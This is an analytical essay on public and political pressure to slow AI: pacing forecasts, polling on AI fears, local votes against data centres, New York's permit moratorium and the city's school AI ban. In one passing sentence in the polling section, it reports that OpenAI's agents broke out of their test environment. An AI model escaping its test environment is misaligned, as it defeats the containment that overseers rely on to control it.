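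Even a sincere delay may achieve very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. In its model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but not its research. Its staff and the AI models that help them can keep looking for better methods, so the next run should use better ones.

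A rule aimed at the research itself would do more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Lifland expects that if every company kept to the longer wait from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The two estimates are similar, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so any mistake in it would affect both.

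None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. But they show that policy can change the timing, and that the effect depends greatly on which activity the policy slows. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research, and wants them to pause that research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

There may not be much time left to change AI's course. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by some point in 2027, a company would probably rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it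 used to and that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speedup.

The forecast for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so the people who expect powerful AI very soon think humans can still affect when it arrives. Such a condition is easy to add, and it doesn't mean they expect a slowdown. But they are plainly not fatalists, since the same post calls it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow down.

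Their record is also a reason for some caution about the dates. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4 percent. Forecasts that change this much in one season are a poor basis for certainty, though the change is not much comfort because the new forecast leaves less time to act.

The group is closer to Barnett and his colleagues on whether superintelligence will ever come. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors believe people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to be ready.

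### Open to whom?

"Nothing has to be" could mean that the course of AI isn't fixed, that governments acting together can change it, or that ordinary citizens can. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

The claim that the outcome isn't fixed is the easiest to defend, and many people inside the industry agree with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of an AI company, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks the size of the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", so for him the open question is how AI arrives. Even if the outcome is open, not everyone may be able to influence it, since the choices that matter most could be those of a few executives.

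Governments, unlike the companies, have the power to impose the penalty in the table. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American companies to slow down almost at once, with little preparation. No such requirement exists, although members of Congress have proposed several bills. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in September that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", after Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its pace on its own.

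American rules wouldn't bind China. Amodei seems to believe the United States can make the risk very small mainly through its own choices. Lifland thinks doing so would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows, and would therefore require an international deal. If Lifland is right about how hard the safety problem is, the United States will have to negotiate with China.

The American and Chinese governments have done little so far. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't limit anything. Grace points out that if the United States would restrain itself were it not for China, then China could obtain American restraint by offering its own. The missile treaty suggests that such offers can work, though the dispute that ended it suggests that the resulting agreements still have to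 be enforced.

Ordinary citizens have the least direct influence, since they have to get a government to act and the government then has to get the companies to change. Residents of Cambridge stopped some research at a few biology laboratories for some months, and New Yorkers kept Amazon from building a headquarters in their city. Vital City's essayist, a former consultant to the Google subsidiary Sidewalk Labs, writes that worries about surveillance also derailed that company's plan for a high-tech district in Toronto. Local people changed what happened near them in all three places, but the biologists carried on elsewhere and Amazon built its second headquarters in Virginia. A data center that one town turns away may likewise go to the next town, unless enough towns refuse.

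## Does public pressure on AI change anything?

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. Whether this changes anything depends on how much they care, whether they act, and whether somebody with power has to respond. The fight over data centers is the best test so far, because officials have had to decide in public and the question has sometimes gone to a vote.

### What Americans tell pollsters

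The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization, surveyed 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but 54 percent of them also thought AI was moving too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

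Most of the people who wanted a slower pace in September seem to have wanted one before that month's alarming news. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63 percent already held that view in February, well before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment or Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, because Pew counted people who weren't sure separately, and 16 percent gave that answer.

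Fear of extinction is harder to measure, because the answer changes so much with the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and a little over half of them were very concerned. "Could potentially" is a low bar, since someone who puts the chance at one percent might reasonably be somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that only 41 percent were concerned that any technology would actually cause the end of the human race, even though that question covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27 percent called human extinction from AI likely,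 as Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

People agree more about what to do. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. In the same poll, 47 percent wanted the companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also describes a public that wants to slow AI but not stop it. Dario Amodei asked for something close to this in September, although 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in people who run AI companies.

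Pollsters have asked much less often whether people think they can influence any of this. In June 2025, about six in ten of the 5,023 adults in another Pew survey wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives, but that is different from wanting a say in what OpenAI trains next. Polls about government come closer to measuring that second kind of influence. A large majority wants rules for AI, but much of it doubts that anyone will write good ones. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well, a larger group than trusted either one. RealClearPolling's overview of several polls, *To AI or Not To AI?*, describes Americans as anxious about AI and says they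 regard its expansion as all but inevitable.

### Does fear move people or paralyze them?

The Argument's poll gives reason to doubt that frightening people will start a movement. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought AI would probably wipe out humanity and still ranked at least two other issues above it.

When the poll was taken, between May 29 and June 3, American voters who expected AI to cause extinction were hardly more likely than others to make it a political priority. This is a rough comparison based on the published figures. Of all voters, 27 percent expected extinction and 25 percent expected it without making AI a priority, so about 2 percent did both. That is around 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, roughly 4 voters in 73 made AI a priority, or between 5 and 6 percent. Given the rounding,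 there may be no difference at all. The poll preceded the summer's alarm, and the gap may have widened since.

One explanation is that the belief is shallow, something people agree with when asked and then forget. Another is that they believe it but see nothing they can do, in which case Jain's "don't care" is unfair to some of them. A voter who thinks AI is coming whoever wins the election has no reason to choose a candidate based on AI.

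Psychologists have studied the second possibility for decades, mostly with health warnings. The standard account is now the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this model, people who receive a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it applies to them. They ignore a threat that seems trivial, but if it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action works and whether they can take it. They deal with the danger if they believe both, and otherwise try to manage their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the person who warned them.

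*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled 127 papers covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. Each study compared a group that received a frightening message with a group that received a milder one or none, then measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means the typical person who received the frightening message ended up further in the intended direction than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

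Fear appeals that also told people they could do something, and that it would help, had an average effect of 0.43, about twice the 0.21 for those that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This suggests that a warning alone has a weak effect but seldom stops people from acting.

Some researchers think even that overstates the effect of bare warnings, because many of the pooled studies measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. In a stricter 2013 analysis, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied both the threat and the advice and then recorded actual behavior. Six qualified. In those six, a stronger threat changed behavior only when people also had good reason to think they could act, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. Gerjo Kok, Peters and others repeated the objection in 2018, criticizing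 Tannenbaum's analysis among other work. Six experiments are not many, but they measured whether people acted, which is what a campaigner would want to know.

Climate change is a closer comparison than sunscreen or cigarettes, since nobody can solve it alone. Fear may get people to post about a problem without getting them to work on it. In a 2024 experiment with about 59,000 people in 63 countries, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven short interventions, including a doom-and-gloom message. That message increased information sharing on social media the most, by 12 percentage points. But none of the eleven made people do more of a tedious online task that earned donations for planting trees, and several made them do less.

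There seems to be no published experiment that warns people about AI, with or without advice on what to do, and then records whether they act. Applying the older findings to AI therefore takes some guesswork. Most of the tested warnings recommended something a person could do alone, like getting vaccinated. No private action makes a misaligned AI system less likely, so advice about AI has to be political, and its success depends on what other people do.

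Mamdani's "nothing has to be" is incomplete as advice. People need to believe that the outcome is uncertain before they will act, and the phrase expresses that, but it doesn't include anything for them to do or a reason to think it would work. The activists outside Webster Hall on October 19 may have understood this better. Yildirim saw them going along the queue with flyers for upcoming protests.

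### Forty-one ballot measures

A proposed data center is easier to campaign against than the risk of human extinction from AI, because it has an address and usually needs approval from a local board whose meetings anyone can attend. The parents who campaigned against chatbots in New York's classrooms had a similarly convenient target.

Opposition to local data centers is widespread, though its level varies between polls. In a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49 percent against new data centers in their area, 21 percent in favor and 30 percent neutral. Quinnipiac polled 1,397 adults in March about "an AI data center in their community" and found 65 percent against, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). As reasons for opposition, 72 percent cited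 electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use.

In a Politico poll summarized in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, initial opinion was very different, with 37 percent in favor of a local data center and only 28 percent against. But support fell to 23 percent if the data center would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. Many of the early supporters seem not to have thought about their energy bills.

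On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost nearly everywhere. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

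That is an extraordinary record for any cause, but it partly reflects which towns vote. A question usually reaches a local ballot because residents are angry enough to put it there or officials are nervous enough to ask. Towns that welcome a data center, or haven't noticed one, don't hold a vote. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an average American town would decide. Unlike a poll, though, they show that opposition can survive a campaign and a secret ballot.

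According to MacFie's summary of the WIRED interview, Mamdani cited Florida's Republican governor to show how broad the opposition is. "Me and Ron DeSantis don't have much in common," he said, yet both opposed these developments. He also mentioned California, where some municipalities have banned data centers outright. San Diego's mayor, Todd Gloria, had recently paused their development by executive order, a decision he discussed in *San Diego Mayor Gloria on data centers, ALPR tech and more* (Hindmon and Bracken, 2026).

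Mamdani is right that the opposition crosses party lines, but the two sides may not want the same things. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans gave similar weight to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but differed much more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. People can unite against a building for incompatible reasons, but it is harder for them to agree on the text of a law.

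They may also have been voting against higher bills, water use and polluted air, which are good reasons to refuse a data center but have little to do with machines escaping human control. A developer who paid for its own power plant and recycled its water could satisfy many opponents and still train the kind of model that frightened Coxon.

### How New York got its pause

New York Governor Kathy Hochul faced public pressure over data centers. In May 2026, she told reporters, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium", and said she didn't want to be inhospitable to a growing industry. In July she imposed a data center moratorium, and by October it was a centerpiece of her reelection campaign (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, 2026).

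On June 4, the state legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop new state permits for one year for data centers that draw 20 megawatts or more at their peak, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Its Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, cited more than 60 memos of support in the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Hochul had not signed or vetoed the bill when she issued Executive Order 62 on July 14.

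The order pauses for one year the environmental permits that the state's Department of Environmental Conservation has discretion to refuse, and only for data centers capable of using at least 50 megawatts. People often call it a ban on construction, but construction can continue on projects that already have their permits. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) adds that the order exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education.

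Under the order, the pause lasts until another state agency finishes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and neighboring communities. Hochul has said that this will take about a year, but the law firm Foley & Lardner found no fixed end date for the pause. Another firm, Anderson Kill, points out that the order does set a time limit for the study, but a late study would presumably prolong the pause.

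The act would go further. Besides setting a lower threshold, it would require data centers above 5 megawatts to meet renewable energy and labor standards, and unlike with an executive order, a later governor could not simply withdraw it. In late summer, about 200 people rallied in Lansing, near Ithaca, to demand that Hochul sign it, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). On stage at Webster Hall, Ilana Glazer asked Mamdani whether he would push the governor to sign, and he answered "yes".

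He may be disappointed. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, thought the order made a veto likely by the end of the year. Bills in New York can take months to reach the governor after passing, and this one still had not reached her in early December, as Dalban reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026). The act was therefore not law at that point, though the order was in force.

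Most likely, public pressure made Hochul act and she chose the mildest action that would count as a response. Her own explanation was that the state had 30 applications pending and that their scale persuaded her to step back. That is believable, since requests to connect data centers to New York's grid had reached nearly 12 gigawatts by May, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). But more than 8 of those gigawatts had joined the queue in 2025, and in May she was still ruling out a pause. She changed her position in the following weeks, after a bill passed and as an election approached.

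The loss was small for the AI industry as a whole. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* compares New York with Virginia, the largest market, which had 11,275 megawatts of data centers in operation. It concludes that a moratorium in Virginia or another big market would matter far more.

### Three days of San Francisco

Mamdani told WIRED that training a version of ChatGPT had taken as much energy as powering San Francisco for three days. The comparison almost certainly comes from a May 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation, in which James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart put the energy used to train GPT-4 at 50 gigawatt-hours.

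The arithmetic is about right if "energy" means electricity. San Francisco uses a little over 5,000 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 14 a day, so 50 gigawatt-hours would last the city roughly three and a half days.

The 50 gigawatt-hour figure is less certain. OpenAI has never published it, so outsiders' estimates depend on leaked reports that the company trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A server holding eight of these chips draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, so 3,125 servers would draw about 20 megawatts. Over 95 days that comes to 46 gigawatt-hours, and cooling the building brings the total to 50 or a little more. The need to rely on leaks for this figure supports Mamdani's complaint about the companies' secrecy.

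So his example is fair, but it concerns a model that OpenAI released in March 2023, and it makes the problem look smaller than it is. If developers built all 12 gigawatts of data centers in New York's queue and ran them at full power, the data centers would use 50 gigawatt-hours in a little over four hours. Many projects in such queues are never built, because developers request power in several places and build in one. But for residents worried about their bills, data centers that run day and night for years are a bigger threat than a single training run.

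### Cancelled, delayed or moved?

Opponents of a data center usually count the developer's withdrawal as a victory. Whether it is also a victory over AI depends on where the developer goes next, which varies from case to case.

In August 2025, under pressure from residents, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the data center access to city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a design that needed far less water for cooling. That October, Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after local protests, and said it would look for another in the same part of the state. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis in September 2025, just before the city council was to vote on it. None of these companies cut back its plans for AI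 as a result.

Local opponents blocked $18 billion worth of American data center projects between May 2024 and March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such opposition. The seven largest technology companies planned to spend around $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, according to an essay in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. These figures cover different periods and builders, but blocked projects were plainly a small share of the total. Nobody appears to have systematically tracked how many of the blocked projects were built elsewhere.

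Local refusals may have little effect until most towns refuse, and then a large one. Suppose a developer tries one town at a time and loses six months with each refusal. If half of all towns refuse, it can expect one refusal before finding a willing town, a delay of six months. If nine in ten refuse, it can expect nine refusals, or four and a half years. Real delays are shorter because developers approach several towns at once, and developers can also go abroad. But delays would still grow slowly over the first few hundred refusals and then sharply, and refusals by the last few willing towns could stop the industry.

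The country was nowhere near that point in November 2026, though it was closer than a year before. If it ever got there, local voters would have limited the computing power available for AI, which Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants governments to do deliberately. The limit would be crude, because town voters can't easily distinguish a data center that trains frontier models from one that stores family photographs.

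### Did fear of AI elect Mamdani?

If anxiety about AI can change a governor's mind, it may also have helped elect Mamdani. City Journal's essay, published while he was still the leading candidate, argued that it might be drawing voters to him. He had won his big majorities among the "laptop class", educated people on middling or good incomes whom chatbots threatened to replace. The essay argued that socialism appeals to a comfortable class that sees its prospects shrinking.

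Two days after the election, Combs's *Is AI layoff uncertainty putting socialist policies in a new light* reported similar ideas from two professors in upstate New York. Peter Yacobucci of Buffalo State University said that AI "injects uncertainty and fear into the electorate" and that Mamdani had shown how identifying voters' fears can win elections. Timothy Kneeland of Nazareth University thought that young people afraid for their jobs would look for security in regulation or public benefits. Combs sensibly added that it was too early to conclude much from one victory with many causes.

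The age gap in the vote is consistent with the thesis, but Mamdani's promised rent freeze would explain it more directly than fear of AI, since young New Yorkers mostly rent. In exit polls, roughly three-quarters of voters under 30 backed Mamdani, while most of those over 65 chose Andrew Cuomo. Surveys quoted in City Journal suggest that the youngest workers feel the most overwhelmed by AI on the job. But more than half of voters named the cost of living as the city's most important issue, and about two-thirds of that group backed Mamdani.

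The "laptop class" also describes Mamdani's voters in the June primary better than his voters in the November election. He lost the Bronx, the city's poorest borough, to Cuomo in the primary but won it in November, so the worries of junior programmers don't easily explain his November coalition.

AI might still have influenced the vote indirectly. Someone who fears losing their job is more likely to worry about rent, and would name rent rather than AI in an exit poll. To test this, a researcher would need to compare voters of the same age, income and politics whose jobs differed in their exposure to AI, and nobody seems to have done this for New York. Other evidence makes a large effect unlikely. Even in the summer of 2026, after another half year of AI news, only 6 percent of voters nationally put AI among their top two issues. And in the 2016 Democratic primaries, more than six years before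 ChatGPT, voters under 30 chose another democratic socialist, Bernie Sanders, by very wide margins.

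## Why did New York bar younger pupils from using generative AI?

Parents' anger about AI led Mamdani's administration to change its policy on the technology in schools. In March 2026, the city's Department of Education advised schools on how to use generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. On September 2, the department barred about two-thirds of its pupils from using generative AI in school for a year.

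Mamdani's stated reason was that young children learn from people and by struggling with hard problems, and that he had seen no independent evidence that AI helps them. The timing of the ban had more to do with the campaign.

### What the ban covers

For the 2026–27 school year, the moratorium bars pupils from using software in which generative AI responds to them directly. It covers every grade from 2-K, the city's classes for two-year-olds, through eighth grade, when pupils are 13 or 14. That is nearly 600,000 children, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

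Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work, monitor behavior or decide who moves up a grade. New York City Public Schools' full policy, headed *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, also limits screen time in general. Pupils through second grade get no individual screen time, and the recommended daily maximum is 30 minutes in grades three to five and 45 minutes in grades six to eight.

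High schools have more freedom. Up to 50,000 students, about 17 percent of the city's high schoolers, can join one of five pilots under a trained teacher. One pilot uses Quill for close reading and writing, and another uses Edia to coach students through math. Brisk Teaching builds practice exercises from material the teacher chooses, Playlab lets students examine AI's answers for bias, and Intel's program has them design AI projects for their neighborhoods. Students in career programs, such as computer science, can also use AI under supervision. The city bans companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade.

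Mamdani said that no student will use a pilot program for more than 45 minutes a week and that "none of these programs are chatbots" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement*, 2026). But Gould reported in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (2026) that some of them include chatbots that help with reading, math and grammar. Mamdani may have meant general-purpose chatbots, since he then named ChatGPT and Claude.

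Every high school student must also take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong. The mayor thinks students need some fluency in AI, but 90 minutes a year is not much time to develop it.

Disabled pupils can still use any technology that their formal support plans require, and pupils learning English can still use the tools they need. An adviser to the mayor gave the example of eye-tracking software, which lets a child who cannot use a keyboard write whole papers. State law requires some of these exceptions.

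The city also said it would drop more than 38 programs that schools were already using, or switch off their AI. One was Amira, a reading tutor used in 222 schools. Officials said another was the digital version of HMH's reading curriculum, the most popular in the city. But HMH said its elementary reading program contained no AI for students to use, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Either the city or HMH was mistaken about the product, or they meant different things by AI.

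### How parents changed the policy

New York had reversed its position on chatbots before. It blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, but by May David Banks, then schools chancellor, was ready to "embrace" it, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

The guidance of March 24, 2026, was closer to Banks's later view. New York City Public Schools (2026) described it as a "traffic light". Brainstorming was green, grading was red, and student use was yellow, which left most decisions to teachers. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*, an outside council that advised on the guidance included people from Google, OpenAI and other companies hoping for contracts with the schools. Kamar Samuels, whom Mamdani had made chancellor in January, told parents that "AI is here" and that the city's job was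 to add safeguards.

Many parents had already organized against AI in schools. Since October 2025, a petition for a two-year pause had gathered about 1,500 signatures, and several of the city's district parent councils had passed resolutions calling for a moratorium. At a town hall on March 15, a middle school pupil handed the petition to Chancellor Samuels. The boy's mother, Kelly Clancy, founded Parents for AI Caution. Samuels replied, "We cannot make fear paralyze us," according to BK Reader's *Brooklyn parents and teachers take aim at AI in schools*.

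The mayor's allies also called for a pause on AI in schools, according to Touré's *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (2026). In the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *AI Moratorium Coalition Rejects DOE Inadequate AI Guidance*, a member of the New York City Democratic Socialists' technology group called on the mayor to order a two-year moratorium immediately. The member wanted parents to have the kind of hearing the administration had already given renters. On April 16, campaigners rallied at City Hall, and children helped deliver the petition to the mayor's office, according to Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall* (2026). That month the city shelved plans for a high school focused on AI.

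By May 8, the department had received more than 6,000 comments, 48 percent of them from educators and 42 percent from parents. On May 26, Samuels admitted, "We missed the mark." He said he had thought people were afraid of the technology, but had found anger and a lack of trust in institutions and in the companies, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). According to research on fear appeals, a warning needs to come with an action that might work. The parents had such an action, because they could ask a specific official to rewrite a document that was still a draft.

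In a June 9 letter published by Class Size Matters (2026), 29 of the City Council's 51 members asked for an immediate pause. They complained that while the public was still commenting, officials were adding AI products, including a version of Google's Gemini that prompted third graders to use AI when they wrote or drew. They also cited a state audit of weak privacy protections and more than 100 breaches of student data in recent years. The signers included a Republican, Joann Ariola, and the chair of the council's technology committee, Carmen De La Rosa, who had contributed a friendly statement to the announcement of the guidance in March.

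The letter wasn't binding, but at a council hearing later that month, officials struggled to say how many schools used AI products or which ones, because schools bought most of their own software and no one consistently tracked it. In early July, Samuels asked principals to stop buying software until the new policy was ready (Chalkbeat, *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases*, 2026). Two weeks before term, principals were still waiting to learn what they could use.

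"Parents forced this," wrote Hidalgo (2026) in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, for the civic technology group BetaNYC. But when Mamdani was asked in September how involved he had been in the change, he credited Samuels and said the March guidance was meant to begin a conversation. Hidalgo's account fits the sequence of events better. The department had invited comments from the start, but the chancellor's admission of missing the mark suggests that the plan did not work as intended.

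The campaigners had wanted a two-year ban that included high schools, but they got a one-year ban that didn't. Samuels said the rules for teachers had not changed since March.

### Inevitable, and necessary

At the September press conference, Mamdani said the technology industry wanted people to believe AI in early education was "not only inevitable but that it is necessary", and he disagreed with both claims.

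Mamdani answered the claim that AI is inevitable by arguing that a technology can be widespread without being appropriate everywhere. He is right about classrooms, because a school system chooses which software to buy. The ban has much less effect on children's use of chatbots at home. Mamdani was also disagreeing partly with his own government, since Samuels had treated AI's arrival as settled in the spring.

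Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which is unsafe for a six-year-old but which a 16-year-old can learn to use. The comparison is a good argument for waiting. People who call AI necessary usually argue that children should start early because adults will work with it. But a child who started second grade in 2026 will finish high school in 2037, when reading and arithmetic should still be useful but skill at prompting a 2026 chatbot will probably be worthless.

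He accepted some of the industry's case for teenagers. He said they were growing up in an "AI-saturated world" and that it would be irresponsible not to prepare them for it. So he thinks schools must adapt to AI at some age, but he disagrees with the companies about which age and who should choose it.

He returned to the companies' motives in his November interview with WIRED. According to MacFie, he said the city would not let a pharmaceutical company help write the curriculum. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. Regulators still consider those trials, but they require the company to state its methods in advance, and they check the data.

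### Is there really no independent evidence?

Mamdani said he had "yet to see a study" showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, except for research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. He was describing what he had seen, so a study he had missed wouldn't make his statement false, but it could still be an unfair summary of the research.

It isn't if AI includes older tutoring software. In 2016, Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues published a federally funded trial in 43 Maine schools. Seventh graders who did their math homework with ASSISTments, a program that gives hints and immediate feedback, scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those who did not. But ASSISTments was not generative AI. Later in the press conference, Mamdani referred specifically to generative AI for the youngest students, which is all the city's ban covers.

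The most favorable recent result for generative AI comes from a company, Google DeepMind. Its *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which teachers led pupils in using a tutor based on Google's Gemini for eight weeks. Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations.

Google DeepMind equates this with more than a year of typical progress. By American standards it would be a little less than a year, since Carolyn Hill and colleagues found in 2008 that US middle school pupils usually gain 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations a year in math. That is still a lot for eight weeks. But the strongest pupils gained the most, which will disappoint anyone who hopes AI tutors will help those furthest behind. Because teachers led the sessions, the result is weak support for leaving a child alone with the tutor.

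Google owns the product, so this is the kind of research that Mamdani set aside. He has some reason to be suspicious. In 2020, Rebecca Wolf and colleagues compared evaluations of American education programs and found substantially larger benefits when the developers had carried out or paid for the study. That is a reason to discount Google's figure, but a randomized trial is too informative to ignore.

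A trial in Tennessee is closer to New York's situation. In 18 middle schools, whose pupils are mostly between 11 and 14, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy, a nonprofit's online lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor added. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small, much like those from Khan Academy without it. A nonprofit doesn't fit Mamdani's description of corporations that stand to profit, but the trial isn't a clear counterexample to his argument, because the gains may have come entirely from the ordinary lessons. It mainly shows that children may not use an AI tutor they are given, and it doesn't measure how much they would learn if they did.

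A study in Ghana also found a positive result. In 2024, Owen Henkel and colleagues reported on about 1,000 pupils in grades three to nine, some of whom used Rori, a math tutor on WhatsApp, for two half-hour sessions a week. After eight months, those pupils were ahead of the others by 0.37 standard deviations. However, at least one of the researchers worked for the school network that built Rori.

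Much of the best independent research, including some of the clearest evidence of harm, concerns older students, whom the city still allows to use AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students either ordinary materials or one of two versions of GPT-4 for math practice. Students with a standard chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems but 17 percent worse than the others on an exam taken without it. They had apparently used the chatbot as a crutch, which is what Mamdani and Samuels fear for younger children. A version designed to give hints rather than answers largely avoided the harm.

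Shael Polakow-Suransky, a former deputy chancellor, described something similar in a Bronx classroom. Students working with an AI math tutor eventually got many of the right answers, but few seemed to understand how fractions become decimals, and their teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to help much. This is only one classroom, but it suggests the software can also take up the teacher's time.

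Mamdani was close to right about generative AI used directly by younger pupils, but wrong if he meant all AI. Few good trials have been done at these ages, though, and the shortage of evidence that AI helps doesn't show that it harms.

What schools should do in the meantime depends on who has the burden of proof. In March, Clancy argued that the city did, and that it should show why AI was better for her children than "a human-centered, traditional classroom". The September policy largely adopts her standard for younger children. That standard is demanding, since schools use many textbooks and worksheets that no one has tested in a randomized trial. The stronger reason to apply it to AI is that these products also collect children's data and companies can change them overnight.

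### Too far, or not far enough?

Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, an antipoverty charity, called a blanket ban through middle school "not the right call". He said educators were using AI tools to make lessons for parents to use at home and to get faster feedback on classroom work. The ban seems to allow the first use, because teachers can still prepare materials with AI, but it rules out software that uses generative AI to give a sixth grader instant feedback. Buery also described the ban as "without exceptions", although it has exceptions for disabled pupils and those learning English.

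Other supporters of AI in education told Gould that school is the best place to learn about the technology because a teacher can supervise. This is a good objection to any rule that leaves children to learn about chatbots on their own. The city addresses it for older students with the literacy lessons and pilots, but the announcement described no AI lessons for younger ones. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, welcomed the high school programs and wanted the city to expand them beyond an hour a week.

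Campaigners in the AI Moratorium Coalition welcomed the removal of Amira but thought the policy was too weak, according to K-12 Dive. Clancy called the pilots a "gift" to the technology industry and a way of shifting teachers' work to AI. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the coalition, wanted tighter rules for high schools because of teenagers' mental health and their use of chatbots as therapists. The ban on companion chatbots partly addresses that concern during the school day, but students are probably more likely to confide in a chatbot at night.

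Mamdani told those who wanted a two-year ban that the city would review the ban after one year and extend it if necessary. This is a fair reason for a short ban, provided the year produces some evidence.

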